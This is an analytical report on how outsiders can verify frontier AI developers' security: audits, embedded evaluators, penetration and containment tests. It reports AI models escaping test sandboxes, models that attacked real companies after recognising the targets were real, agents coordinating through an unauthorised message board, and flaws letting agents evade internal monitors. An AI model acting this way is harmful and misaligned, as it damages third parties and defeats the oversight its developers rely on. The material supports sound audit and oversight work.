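These cases also count in favour of self-assessment, because the public learned of them from the companies. OpenAI published its finding about Astra the day after reaching it. Anthropic admitted in its August 2026 risk report that, from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not covered the platforms on which contractors rate the models' answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access to the models without these filters. The gap concerned misuse, not the theft of weights, but it shows that a promised safeguard can be missing for 11 months without the company noticing.

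The credit such disclosures deserve depends on what the companies leave out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the August report reassuring overall, provided that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst, which readers have no way to check. Companies can also admit to dangerous capabilities more easily than to weak security, because calling a model dangerously powerful also advertises it. Outsiders can test a model's abilities once it is on sale, but not the security of the network that holds its weights.

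The best argument for letting developers assess their own security is that only their staff know which unreleased models exist, what those models can do and how the internal systems connect. An outsider with a checklist could easily miss an old copy of the weights or a forgotten internet connection. Any assessment therefore has to start with what the staff know, but that doesn't mean the company should have the final say on whether its security is adequate.

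Developers also have good reason not to publish everything. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) says it removes some details from the public version to avoid informing attackers. The public version can be hard to evaluate. The company's main security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027, and Anthropic itself will decide whether it has met that goal.

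One of Anthropic's earlier goals shows how much room a developer has when it judges its own progress. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original plan for a trial of extreme security practices that would include isolated networks and matching physical protection. Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from May to September so that it could work on more urgent improvements. In October it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal, although it had not focused on physical security. It disclosed this, but a stricter examiner might have called the goal partly met.

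The need for secrecy is a reason not to publish network plans, but a company could still show them to an outsider such as an independent auditor. Anthropic already shares its complete roadmap with every full-time employee and its complete risk reports with at least 200 of them. An auditor bound to confidentiality would add little to the risk of a leak and, unlike an employee, would not need the company's approval to keep a job.

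## Independent audit: what it adds and what it still lacks

A full audit has four parts: criteria that the company did not write, an auditor that the company does not control, access to evidence that the public cannot see, and a published opinion. A consultant whom Larch hires to review its network plans is not an auditor, even if the consultant is honest and sees everything, because Larch could decide what the consultant examines, choose the criteria and keep the findings private.

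### What ordinary security audits supply

The general schemes for information security have all four parts, at least in outline. Frontier AI has only some of them.

| Part | ISO 27001 | SOC 2 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | An international standard with 93 reference controls | Criteria from the American accountants' institute, AICPA | Mostly the developer's own framework; standards for strong protection are still drafts |
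| Auditor | A certification body, usually with accreditation from a national authority | A licensed accounting firm | An organisation that the developer picks, without accreditation for this work |
| Access | Documents, interviews and site visits | The same, often with tests of controls over several months | Whatever the developer agrees to in a contract |
| Opinion | A certificate that states its scope | A detailed report, usually only for customers who promise confidentiality | A public report, often with redactions |

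Both established schemes leave many decisions to the company. Larch would pay the auditor and decide which part of its business to submit. It could get an ISO 27001 certificate for its billing system and leave out the research cluster. The certificate would state that limit, but few people who saw the logo on Larch's website would look it up. For SOC 2, Larch would design its own controls to meet the accountants' criteria, and the auditor would check whether they were suitable. In the more thorough version, the auditor would also check whether the controls had worked over a period of months. Neither scheme specifies how strong an attacker the controls must stop.

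Auditors in these schemes also rely heavily on samples, which can show that a company generally follows its rules but can easily miss a single exception. Suppose Larch has 400 storage servers and the auditor inspects 40 of them at random. If 20 of the 400 lack encryption, the sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If a single server holds a forgotten copy of the weights, the chance of finding it is only 10%, even though that copy may be all a thief needs.

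The criteria are probably the weakest part of a frontier AI audit. An auditor can check Larch against Larch's own framework, but then Larch has set the criteria it is judged by. RAND's SL3 list or the SL5 draft would be stricter, although neither was a finished standard when this autumn's audits began. Outside evaluators already have a standard for their own work, called AEF-1. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* describes it as a set of minimum operating conditions from an association called the AI Evaluator Forum. Among other things, it requires evaluators to publish a policy on how they disclose the vulnerabilities they find. AEF-1 helps readers judge the evaluator, but it doesn't define how secure a developer should be.

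### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, sets out what audits of these companies should look like. An auditor would verify the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks are necessary because Larch might deliver the SL2 protection it promised, and an auditor could still conclude that SL2 is too weak for a model that is good at hacking.

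The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security failures such as the theft of a model, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They cover the whole company, including its hardware, its decision-making and the models that only its staff use. An audit limited to released products would have missed Larch's successor model.

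Audits differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues grade them on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which they consider the highest level in current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public evidence, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole organisation. An AAL-3 auditor assumes even less, and an AAL-4 auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

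For now, the paper recommends that all frontier AI be audited at AAL-1 or above, and that the leading companies reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so the paper calls for research and early pilots.

A security level such as SL3 describes how strong the protection is, while an assurance level such as AAL-2 describes how confident an outsider can be in the auditor's findings. A thorough AAL-2 audit could therefore find that Larch has only reached SL1, and a company with excellent defences may never have let anyone check them.

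### One claim, checked with increasing care

Suppose Larch claims that the criminal group in RAND's scale could not copy its weights. That group has ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. The paper on auditing does not work through this case, but its levels suggest roughly how the checks would differ.

If Larch only reports on itself, the public sees a one-sentence claim in its framework and perhaps a list of measures such as encryption and background checks. Outsiders don't learn how many people have access, how often the security team grants exceptions, or what happened the last time somebody attacked the system. Larch's managers may not know all of this either, so they could believe the claim even if it is false.

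In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might read Larch's internal policies, watch an engineer demonstrate the key management system, interview the head of security and see the latest penetration test report. The auditor could confirm that Larch encrypts the official copy of the weights and that only 20 people can copy it. But Larch would have chosen most of the documents and interviewees, and would have supplied the list of places where copies exist. If Larch had forgotten a copy on an old test server, the list wouldn't include it.

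At AAL-2, the auditor would choose more of the evidence. They could search every storage system for files of about one terabyte, compare the list of authorised people with the raw access logs, and talk to engineers who bend the rules when a deadline is close. The search would probably find the copy on the test server, unless somebody had compressed or split it. The auditor would still depend on Larch for some basic facts, and might not notice if Larch did not mention a cluster it rents from another firm, or if someone edited the logs before handing them over.

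Higher levels would need evidence that Larch can't easily falsify. The auditor might compare purchase records for chips and storage with the machines on the network, or use logs that the hardware signs as it writes them. Even AAL-4 would only rule out deception, and Larch could be honest and still be wrong about its security. OpenAI's models reached the internet in July through a previously unknown flaw, which truthful answers from the staff would not have revealed. An auditor could conclude at most that Larch has the measures that experts expect to stop such a group, that those measures worked when tested, and that there is no sign of a theft.

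According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, changes at a company can also make parts of an audit misleading within days or weeks. The paper proposes that each finding state its assumptions and expire when they no longer hold. It also proposes automated monitoring of things that change quickly and a new review after a serious incident or a major release. If an engineer at Larch connects the practice network to the internet the day after the auditor leaves, an annual audit might not catch it for a year, but an automated check of the network's settings could catch it the same day.

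### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded assessors have the deepest access of any outsiders so far. They work inside a developer and are meant to have close to the same access as staff. Anthropic and OpenAI promised such arrangements in September 2026, after that summer's containment failures.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to judge evidence that it considers too sensitive to publish. The team has six members, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). They have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages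 its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

OpenAI followed a month later with four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduces:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists their questions, such as whether training rewards models for subverting controls and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.
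- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs.

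The best-documented agreement for each company shows that Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms differ. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the financial terms of METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's own agreement in unusual detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
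|---|---|---|
| Payment | None; Anthropic supplied free use of its models | None; OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models, selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Redactions | Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November reports; the terms it announced in October limit redactions to narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
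| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI sees the report first; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Openness about limits | METR can say whether it finds a redaction justified | Transluce will report which access it requested and what OpenAI refused |

Anthropic's terms for external review improved quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes an earlier METR engagement in which Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, but a reader of a favourable review under such terms cannot tell whether the company would have blocked or redacted an unfavourable one.

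OpenAI has more influence over timing. Its principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*), and its protocols for embedded assessors provide for disclosure periods. Security researchers commonly accept a delay when early publication would reveal a flaw that attackers could exploit. This argument is weaker for a finding that nobody could exploit, such as a flaw in how OpenAI tests its models for deception.

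Critics think OpenAI's programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

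OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four organisations good choices and welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it. But he agrees that it doesn't keep Altman's promise.

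For security, the scope of the work is a bigger limitation than the missing messages. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. This covers part of containment, because METR and Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI would notice a misbehaving model. But none of the four assignments examines whether a thief could copy the weights, or whether the network would contain a model if the monitoring failed. METR's autumn publications on Anthropic dealt with misaligned models and automated research. If Larch admitted embedded assessors on the same terms, its claim about the criminal group would therefore still be a self-report. The independent security reviews in the EU's code could fill some of this gap if reviewers are allowed to look beyond the systems the company shows them.

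### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best available evidence of what a well-placed outsider can change, although they concern the pace of research rather than security.

In May, METR (2026) assessed the part of Anthropic's February report on models automating research and development. METR thought that Anthropic's evidence did not establish that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but agreed with that conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that a reader without METR's access would have had trouble finding. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

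The August report had a more consequential problem. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

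The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far less than the uncertainty in such an estimate. It matters because a doubling of the normal rate of progress is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, the public report understated the acceleration.

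METR published its own estimate on the same day. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people had worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, reviewing internal data and holding about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The estimates of the rate were too uncertain for anyone to show that it was below two.

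Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, though METR's review may not have been the reason. But METR clearly changed what the public knew. The discrepancy was between the public and private versions of a report, so only someone who had read both could find it. METR also had a number to check against. If Anthropic had promised to act when research became "much faster", no one could have judged from a calculated factor of 1.97 whether it had to act.

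Readers still can't retrace most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

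Financial auditors don't publish their working papers either, but investors can still rely on their opinions because the accounting rules are public and an auditor who ignores them can lose their licence. METR had no agreed method for measuring the acceleration of research and no licence to lose, so trust in its opinion depends more on its reputation.

### Auditors as a way in

An outside auditor with deep access gives attackers another target. If Larch's auditor keeps a list of unrepaired weaknesses on a badly protected laptop, a thief could steal the laptop and skip months of work.

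Evaluators attract attackers. METR (2026) disclosed in August that someone had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models the previous March and used a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had mistakenly left exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes that neither incident gave anyone sensitive information. It still treated both as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

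Auditors usually examine the most sensitive material on the developer's own premises or devices, so that it need not enter the auditors' systems. METR's team uses Anthropic's laptops, and Transluce's staff will work on OpenAI's premises and devices. Brundage and colleagues also suggest showing some information to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share.

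An auditor testing whether model weights could be stolen rarely needs to read them. At Larch, the auditor could place a worthless file of the same size next to the real one, ask an engineer to try to copy it out, and see whether anything blocks the transfer or anyone raises an alarm. The public would get a summary, and the full list of weaknesses would go to Larch's board and perhaps a regulator.

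These precautions make the audit less independent. A company that issues an auditor's laptop can normally record what the auditor reads and whom they write to. OpenAI's rule about unapproved employees may help prevent leaks, but it could also discourage the one engineer who remembers the copy on the old test server from speaking up. According to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which puts some pressure on the company, but readers may not learn what it refused to confirm.

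A separate, confidential channel for employees would reduce this problem without opening the network further. Transluce already has a similar channel for its own disputes over access or redactions, which it can take directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

### Who chooses the auditor

Developers currently choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Refusing payment helps, and Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. But evaluators still can't do this work without access, which the company can decline to renew.

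Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison fits their daily work better than it fits their power. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and the regulator they work for can order the bank to change. METR can't give Anthropic such orders and has no legal right to stay.

Goodfire's position at OpenAI is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, since the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It may well make the models safer, but it isn't an audit in the full sense.

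Several of the people who recommend audits also work for organisations that conduct them. Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, ten months before OpenAI selected all three. This overlap is a good reason to let someone else decide who qualifies as an auditor. It doesn't make the proposal wrong, and most people with the necessary experience probably work at such organisations or at the developers.

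The paper proposes several safeguards against capture. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving to or from a company they audit. Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping around for the most accommodating auditor. An accreditation programme would certify auditors at different levels and in different specialities, which matters for security because people skilled at testing a model for deception may not know how to inspect a key management system. The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US board that has overseen the auditors of listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

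A more radical remedy is for a neutral body to assign auditors and pay them from fees collected from all developers. Larch would still pay its share, but it could no longer reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract. The neutral body would need a large enough pool of qualified auditors and enough technical knowledge to choose the right ones. Both are scarce, so a hurried scheme might replace captured experts with independent auditors who lack the expertise to do the work.

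The shortage also limits how deep an audit can go. METR spent roughly 28 person-weeks on its work at Anthropic, which addressed a single question. The criminal group of ten professionals that RAND describes would put in about 130 person-weeks in three months. An auditor with inside access can learn much more per week than an outside attacker, but 28 person-weeks would cover little of a whole company's security.

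### Audits that reassure too much

A poor audit can mainly protect the developer and leave the public worse off than no audit, even if nobody lies. Suppose an evaluator spends six weeks testing whether Larch's model deceives its users and finds little. Larch then advertises that independent experts have audited its safety. Customers assume the experts also checked its network security, legislators see less need for an inspector, and after a theft Larch's lawyers cite the audit as proof that the company took reasonable care.

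California's law leaves room for something like this, and so would any rule that required developers to hire an auditor without specifying what the auditor must examine.

The best defence is an opinion that is hard to misquote. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that opinions follow a standard structure, stating the scope, level of assurance, reasoning and conclusions. For Larch, the first line might read, "AAL-1; behaviour of one model; we did not examine the security of the weights." Some evaluators already do part of this. Apollo Research considers its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to its agreement with OpenAI, and Transluce will document its working conditions under the AEF-1 standard.

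Auditors who probe a company's systems in good faith may need legal protection from lawsuits, or they will avoid the most useful tests. But if that protection also covers harm caused by careless auditing, or covers the company itself, victims may have nobody to hold responsible. Brundage and colleagues therefore want to limit the protection to auditors who follow established best practice and to avoid such a gap in liability.

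None of this helps if the least secure developers decline to be audited. British MPs have proposed closing that gap by law, but customers and insurers could also apply pressure. The paper suggests that governments require audits when they buy AI for fields such as health and defence, and require frontier developers to carry explicit insurance for AI-related risks. An insurer that might have to pay for a theft of Larch's weights could require an AAL-2 opinion on their security before selling Larch a policy. Larch would then have a commercial reason to admit an auditor who might find the copy on the old test server.

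## Penetration testers and cybersecurity firms

Penetration testers attack a company's systems, with its permission, to see how far they can get, whereas auditors mostly compare what a company does with what it should do. Software companies have bought penetration tests for decades, and frontier developers buy them too, though they publish little about the results. In 2026, one outside security firm drew more attention than any other because its own test environment had failed.

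### From scope to retest

Suppose Larch wants to know whether someone who tricks an employee out of a password could use it to reach the model weights. It hires a security firm, and they agree on the scope, which is the list of systems the testers may attack. Larch includes its office network and storage servers. It leaves out a cluster it rents from another company, because it can't authorise an attack on somebody else's machines.

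Next, the rules of engagement set the dates, forbid certain actions, such as damaging data or reading customers' files, and name a person to call if something breaks or the testers find traces of a real intruder. The written permission also protects the testers, who could otherwise be prosecuted.

Larch then decides what access the testers start with. They might get only public information, an ordinary employee's account, or the full network plans and source code. Starting with only public information imitates an outsider most closely, but the team may spend most of its time getting past the first login page. Larch gives the testers an employee's laptop because it assumes an attacker will eventually trick someone on its staff.

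During the attack, the testers record each step and stop once they have demonstrated the weakness. If only a few managers know about the exercise, it also tests whether the security staff notice the attack. Security firms call this broader kind of exercise red teaming. AI companies use the same term for attempts to make a model misbehave, so a company's announcement about "red teaming" may not concern its network at all.

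The testers' report describes each weakness, how serious it is and how to repair it. Larch makes the repairs, and the testers then repeat the attacks that worked. Companies can easily neglect this retest, because a flaw looks settled once an engineer has written the fix. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes an internal campaign in which more than 250 people looked for flaws across more than 100 service areas. Staff later found that some fixes accepted into the code were not running on the company's machines.

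### Other ways to look for flaws

| Check | What Larch would learn | Who decides where to look | Usual payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Whether it meets the criteria | The auditor, within the agreed criteria | A fee for the work |
| Penetration test | Whether this team could get in by the permitted routes | The testers, within Larch's scope | A fee for the work |
| Bug bounty | Which flaws outsiders have found and chosen to report | Each researcher, within published rules | A reward for each valid flaw |
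| Test of a model's behaviour | What the model does when it gets the chance | Whoever designs the tasks | A fee, free use of the model, or nothing |

OpenAI pays outside researchers to report flaws in its systems. Its highest reward rose from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025 (eWeek, *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*, 2025). By November 2026 it had reached nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws (Ticong, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, 2026). A higher reward gives a finder more reason to report a flaw instead of selling it, although a foreign state would presumably pay far more for a route to a frontier model's weights. OpenAI runs a separate bounty for ways to abuse its products that don't count as security vulnerabilities.

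A bug bounty attracts many people with different approaches, and it costs little in rewards when they find nothing. But participants don't have to examine any particular system, and outsiders generally can't reach an internal test network, so a bounty would probably not have uncovered the forgotten internet connection at Larch.

### Starting where the model starts

In a containment test, unlike a usual penetration test, the testers start inside, with the same account, tools and network access as the model, and try to reach things the model should not. At Larch they would check whether they could get from the practice network to the internet, other company machines, stored passwords, or the software that scores the model and records its actions. They would also check whether an alarm goes off and whether staff can stop the run. Larch should actually trigger the emergency stop, because OpenAI's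 automatic shutdown failed when the company needed it in September.

Testers should also check whether models can communicate with each other. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack its new training environment, they found ways out and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Communication between agents had already mattered in the Hugging Face attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them went on to join the attack. A tester who looked only for an internet connection could have missed the board.

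The monitoring needs testing as well, because a policy that promises to monitor agents does not show how much of their activity is covered. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test of how much of OpenAI's internal agent activity the company monitored and whether agents could disable or evade the monitors. The testers had access to the codebase and interviewed about a dozen staff. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that one flaw could have hidden hundreds of agent actions. The testers also estimated that, on one internal interface, only 75% to 94% of the activity by OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring.

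OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but Cross notes that the testers have not verified the fixes, so the engagement included every stage except the retest.

### Who does the work

OpenAI has announced several arrangements with security firms. SecurityWeek reported that SpecterOps would carry out continuous simulated attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI said that researchers from Cathedral would work alongside its staff, using OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in its defences. Four days later it announced an arrangement with Hacktron, which will test the connections between OpenAI's systems and outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). These connections are sensible to test because the attacker in the Uber case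 got in with a supplier's valid credentials.

Governments do some of this work too. OpenAI says its voluntary agreements with AISI and AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, have included end-to-end security testing of products.

METR (2026) carried out a three-week exercise at Anthropic that was much like the one at OpenAI. Its tester found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring and security of internal agents. None seriously undermined the main claims in the Anthropic risk report that described those systems, and Anthropic had fixed some of the vulnerabilities by the time METR published its summary in March.

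| Tester and developer | Target | Findings made public |
|---|---|---|
| SpecterOps, OpenAI | Corporate, cloud and production systems | None with the announcement |
| Cathedral, OpenAI | OpenAI's defences in general | None with the announcement, which preceded the work |
| Hacktron, OpenAI | Connections to outside services | None with the announcement |
| METR and Redwood Research, OpenAI | Monitoring of internal agents | A short account of a 61-page internal report |
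| METR, Anthropic | Monitoring and security of internal agents | A summary |
| Irregular; OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | The models' hacking ability | Accounts of incidents, mostly from the developers |

Irregular tested these companies' models, so its work does not show who attacks Google's or Meta's own networks. xAI is not one of the four developers involved in Irregular's incidents.

The exercises METR took part in have produced more public information than the commercial arrangements so far. This is unsurprising, since clients pay security firms for a private list of flaws to fix, and publishing that list too early would help attackers. But a developer could publish the scope of the test, the number of serious flaws and the share it has fixed without helping attackers much.

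### Irregular's open door

Irregular is an Israeli startup that builds and runs hacking exercises for AI models. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-authored RAND's report on protecting model weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Lahav had studied how to secure a frontier developer more closely than most people, yet his firm's test machines had an open connection to the internet.

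The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular that neither company noticed.

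In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised that the target was real but continued. In another exercise, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it realised that the target was real.

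Anthropic found these cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure in July. The earliest dated from April, and the two victims Anthropic had contacted had not noticed anything. The break-ins occurred in six runs, about one in 23,500. Someone who read the records of 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing a break-in.

OpenAI, Meta and Google also had incidents in Irregular's exercises. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular says all the incidents came from the same problem and that it told the developers in late July. One supplier's mistake partly explains what had looked like several developers separately losing control of their models, though the Hugging Face attack and AISI's incident that summer had other causes. The incidents in Irregular's exercises show how, in a small market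 for specialist testers, one firm's error can affect most of the leading developers.

Lahav said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for these tests and that Irregular had fixed this the same day (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, 2026). He presumably meant the day Irregular learned of the error, because the earliest break-in was about three months before.

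Anthropic first considered the incidents more an operational failure than a model failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also identified motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions as problems with the models. These judgements can both be right, since the models behaved worse than Anthropic wanted, but a closed network would have kept their actions from reaching a stranger's computer.

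According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic now requires its outside testers to use hardened sandboxes without internet access, monitor tests continuously and confirm whether each task is possible. The last rule matters because a model that can't reach its intended target often tries another way to finish the task.

### Why test when documents are cheaper

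The Irregular case is also the best argument for testing containment directly. Anyone who reviewed the paperwork would have read that the models had no internet access, since even the models were instructed that they had none. A tester at one of the machines could have discovered within a minute that they did have access by trying to open a public web page.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that reviewing the method of a model evaluation can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. Reviewing a network's documents has the same limit, because they leave out connections that people have forgotten but that intruders and models can still use.

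A yearly test goes out of date as easily as a yearly audit. Automatic checks before every run can catch simple faults, such as an open connection, so expensive human testers can look for less obvious ones.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose Larch's testers find no way to the weights. Before the test, the head of security estimated that there was a 50% chance that a usable route existed, and that a good team would find such a route 80% of the time. On those estimates, there was a 10% chance (0.5 × 0.2) that a route existed and the team would miss it, and a 50% chance that no route existed. After the clean result, the chance that a route exists is therefore 10/60, or about 17%. That is an improvement, but few people would call the weights secure if there were a one-in-six chance that a usable route to them existed.

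A second team of equal skill would bring the figure down to about 4% if its blind spots were independent of the first team's. But if both teams work within the same scope, they share their largest blind spot, the rented cluster. Neither team is allowed to touch it, so no number of tests within that scope would find a route through it.

The result also goes out of date. Rein and Kaufman examined OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July and did not evaluate the changes then in progress. Their public account appeared three months later. A containment test can go out of date even if the network doesn't change, because a network that contained this year's model may not contain next year's.

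Time is another limit. Rein and Kaufman's exercise took about six person-weeks, far less than the 28 METR later spent at Anthropic, so it can't have been exhaustive.

A test that finds flaws is easier to interpret than a clean one because it proves that those flaws existed, whatever the team's skill, and a retest shows whether the repairs work. A developer that reports 12 serious findings and 12 successful retests tells the public more than one that reports a clean test without describing its scope. But the developer that reports findings may look worse in a headline, which gives companies a reason to prefer easy tests or publish nothing.

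### The client's hand on the scope

The client decides what the testers may attack, and usually what they may publish. Some limits are unavoidable, as with the cluster that Larch rents. Others leave out parts that the company would rather not discuss, and a reader who sees only the result can't tell which limits were unavoidable.

The independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack was not a penetration test, but OpenAI, though cooperative, controlled its scope much as a client would in one. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues state that the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's planned repairs were all out of scope. OpenAI did invite them back twice and supply more complete records after they pointed out gaps, so a planned two-day visit grew to six days. They also report that, beyond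 what they note in the text, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

Commercial firms have less freedom to speak. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that on 7 August Irregular would not say whether the problem had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Google's case became public six weeks later. Irregular may have been bound by contract to keep its clients' secrets, and its investigation was still under way, but its silence meant the public had to wait for each client to come forward.

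Developers can also withhold the evidence behind their reassurances. Anthropic said the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. In a letter to the company, US Rep. Casar's office called this "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" without the logs. Anthropic withheld most of the records from the public to protect the affected organisations, but it has agreed to give METR wide access to them. That is a reasonable compromise, although everyone else has to rely on METR.

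Testing firms can depend on the developer for tools as well as income. Cathedral will use OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's systems, and firms must apply to OpenAI to use its most advanced hacking models for defensive work. A firm that published an embarrassing report could in theory lose both a client and its best tools. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has punished a tester for this, but a firm might soften its findings without being threatened. Even METR, which took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

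### No rating for a sandbox

After the summer's failures, customers have reason to ask which firms run safe test environments. Whiteley (2026), in *The AI escape is a red herring*, argues that the real problem is the inability to tell a good sandbox from a bad one. Irregular's case supports this argument, since its impressive client list gave no sign of the missing isolation. The Frontier Model Forum had already noted in 2025 that few organisations could assess frontier models rigorously and that the lack of technical standards made their results hard to compare.

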